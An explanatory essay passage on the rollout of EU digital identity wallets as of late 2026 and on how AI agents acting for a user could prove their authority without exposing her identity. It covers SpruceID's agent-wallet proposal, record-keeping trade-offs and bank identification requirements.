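Few Europeans can use a complete wallet as of early December 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, said no wallet had been deployed or certified as of early in the year. Version 3.0 of the technical framework followed amended legal rules published in July. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* says later updates will bring small fixes rather than major changes, so zero-knowledge proofs may have to be added to the existing design.

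Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet by mid-September. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) had reported the launch of Romania's ROWallet earlier that month. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a company's tracker, covered 37 jurisdictions, ten of them outside the EU, and on 26 October listed three wallets in production and eight in public pilots. It counted Denmark's AltID as live although the app lacked some of the wallet's functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline.

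According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said at the start of December that practically no country would meet that deadline. The Commission was still developing the certification requirements. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a country can release an app before it has a certified wallet with every required function.

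Digital rights groups warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The delay leaves time to improve the safeguards, but not much if governments build the current design into their systems first.

The wallet alone also doesn't solve Ana's problem with agents. Its credentials depend on a key in her phone or another secure device, so she can't simply copy them to an agent in a data centre. She could use the wallet to approve a mandate, but if every site saw the same mandate, the sites could link her errands even if the wallet itself was private.

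### Who should keep the records?

SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* proposes that people keep the records themselves. SpruceID sells digital identity systems to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its description of the alternatives is useful. If a platform keeps the whole record of users, agents and actions, it is easy to find who is responsible, but governments and thieves may want that data. If several companies each run part of an agent, none of them may be able to vouch for the whole chain from user to action. Attaching the user's name to every request would restore that link, but SpruceID warns that it would create a "distributed tracking mesh".

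SpruceID proposes an "agent wallet" that holds credentials from different issuers. One might tie the agent to its principal, another might come from a bank, and others might state what the agent is allowed to do. The agent would show each site only the relevant proof. Regulated intermediaries, such as banks, would hold the link between the agent and the person and reveal it under legal process.

SpruceID says that the number of people eligible for credentials held in wallets has risen from about 65 million in 2021 to more than 840 million. The increase shows that governments and companies are building the infrastructure, but being eligible for a credential is different from having one. The figure also appears to include the European rollout, which most countries have yet to complete.

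Keeping the records with Ana would make large-scale surveillance harder, because an investigator could no longer get a million people's histories from one company. It would protect Ana herself less, since a thief with her unlocked phone could read everything, and an employer or a border official could press her to show it. The European wallet has a similar weakness, because its dashboard must list every transaction and the data exchanged. If Ana lost her phone, she could also lose the history unless she had an encrypted backup.

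Ana could also hide evidence. If her record showed that she had told the agent to pay £1,500, she might delete it and blame the operator. The landlord can protect himself by keeping a signed receipt for his own dealings with her. A dated log containing a hash of her instructions combined with a random number could show whether she had altered them. Neither would force her to produce the instructions, though a court could draw its own conclusions if she refused.

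Even if the wallet stays on Ana's phone, the company that runs her agent can still see her errands, so SpruceID's proposal needs to come with limits on the data that platforms keep.

In comments to the US standards agency NIST, SpruceID (2026) recommends that every agent have a unique identifier within its operating environment. An operator needs to know which of its agents to stop, so this is reasonable if the identifier stays within that environment. If the agent showed the same identifier to the clinic and the landlord, the identifier would become a single pseudonym across all sites.

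### Where a service needs a name

Some services have good reasons to identify people. A bank has to know its customers to detect money laundering, obey sanctions and return stolen money to the right person. Bormann and Lehmann use opening a bank account as their example of full identification, and SpruceID accepts that regulated financial products may need a strong link to a principal. A bank that accepted an anonymous credential from Ana's agent would be easier to defraud, and Ana might be the victim.

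This argument supports giving her name to the bank, but not to a clinic that is only checking for spam or to a public website, where SpruceID sees no reason for an agent to reveal who sent it. *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends clearly separating cases in which wallet users must identify themselves from those in which they must not. That seems better than letting each site decide, because a name is useful for marketing and debt collection even when the service doesn't need it.

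Ana could confine identification to the bank by proving her name there once, when she opened the account. Her agent would then use a pseudonym and a key that worked only at that bank, and would not attach her name to anything it sent elsewhere. The bank could also limit identification when it looked for fraud. The EDPS suggests that investigators who need to link suspicious transactions first do so without identifying the user, and find out who the user is only if the case requires it.

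The bank will still learn about some of Ana's other errands from her payments, including the landlord's deposit and possibly the pharmacy and the clinic. Private payment methods could hide whom she pays, but they would make it harder to trace stolen money. Short retention periods and a ban on using payment records for advertising are more modest remedies, and Ana would have to trust the bank to comply.

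Wallets and agents could make unnecessary requests for names more common. A shop has a reason to keep its forms short, because long ones put off some customers. It has less reason when a wallet can answer in one tap or an agent can answer without Ana noticing. EU users will be able to report excessive requests to a data protection authority, but only if they know about them. Ana could tell her agent to give her name only to the bank and the pharmacy unless she changes the rule. Some landlords will ignore an enquiry without a name, and she will then have to decide whether she wants the flat enough to give hers.
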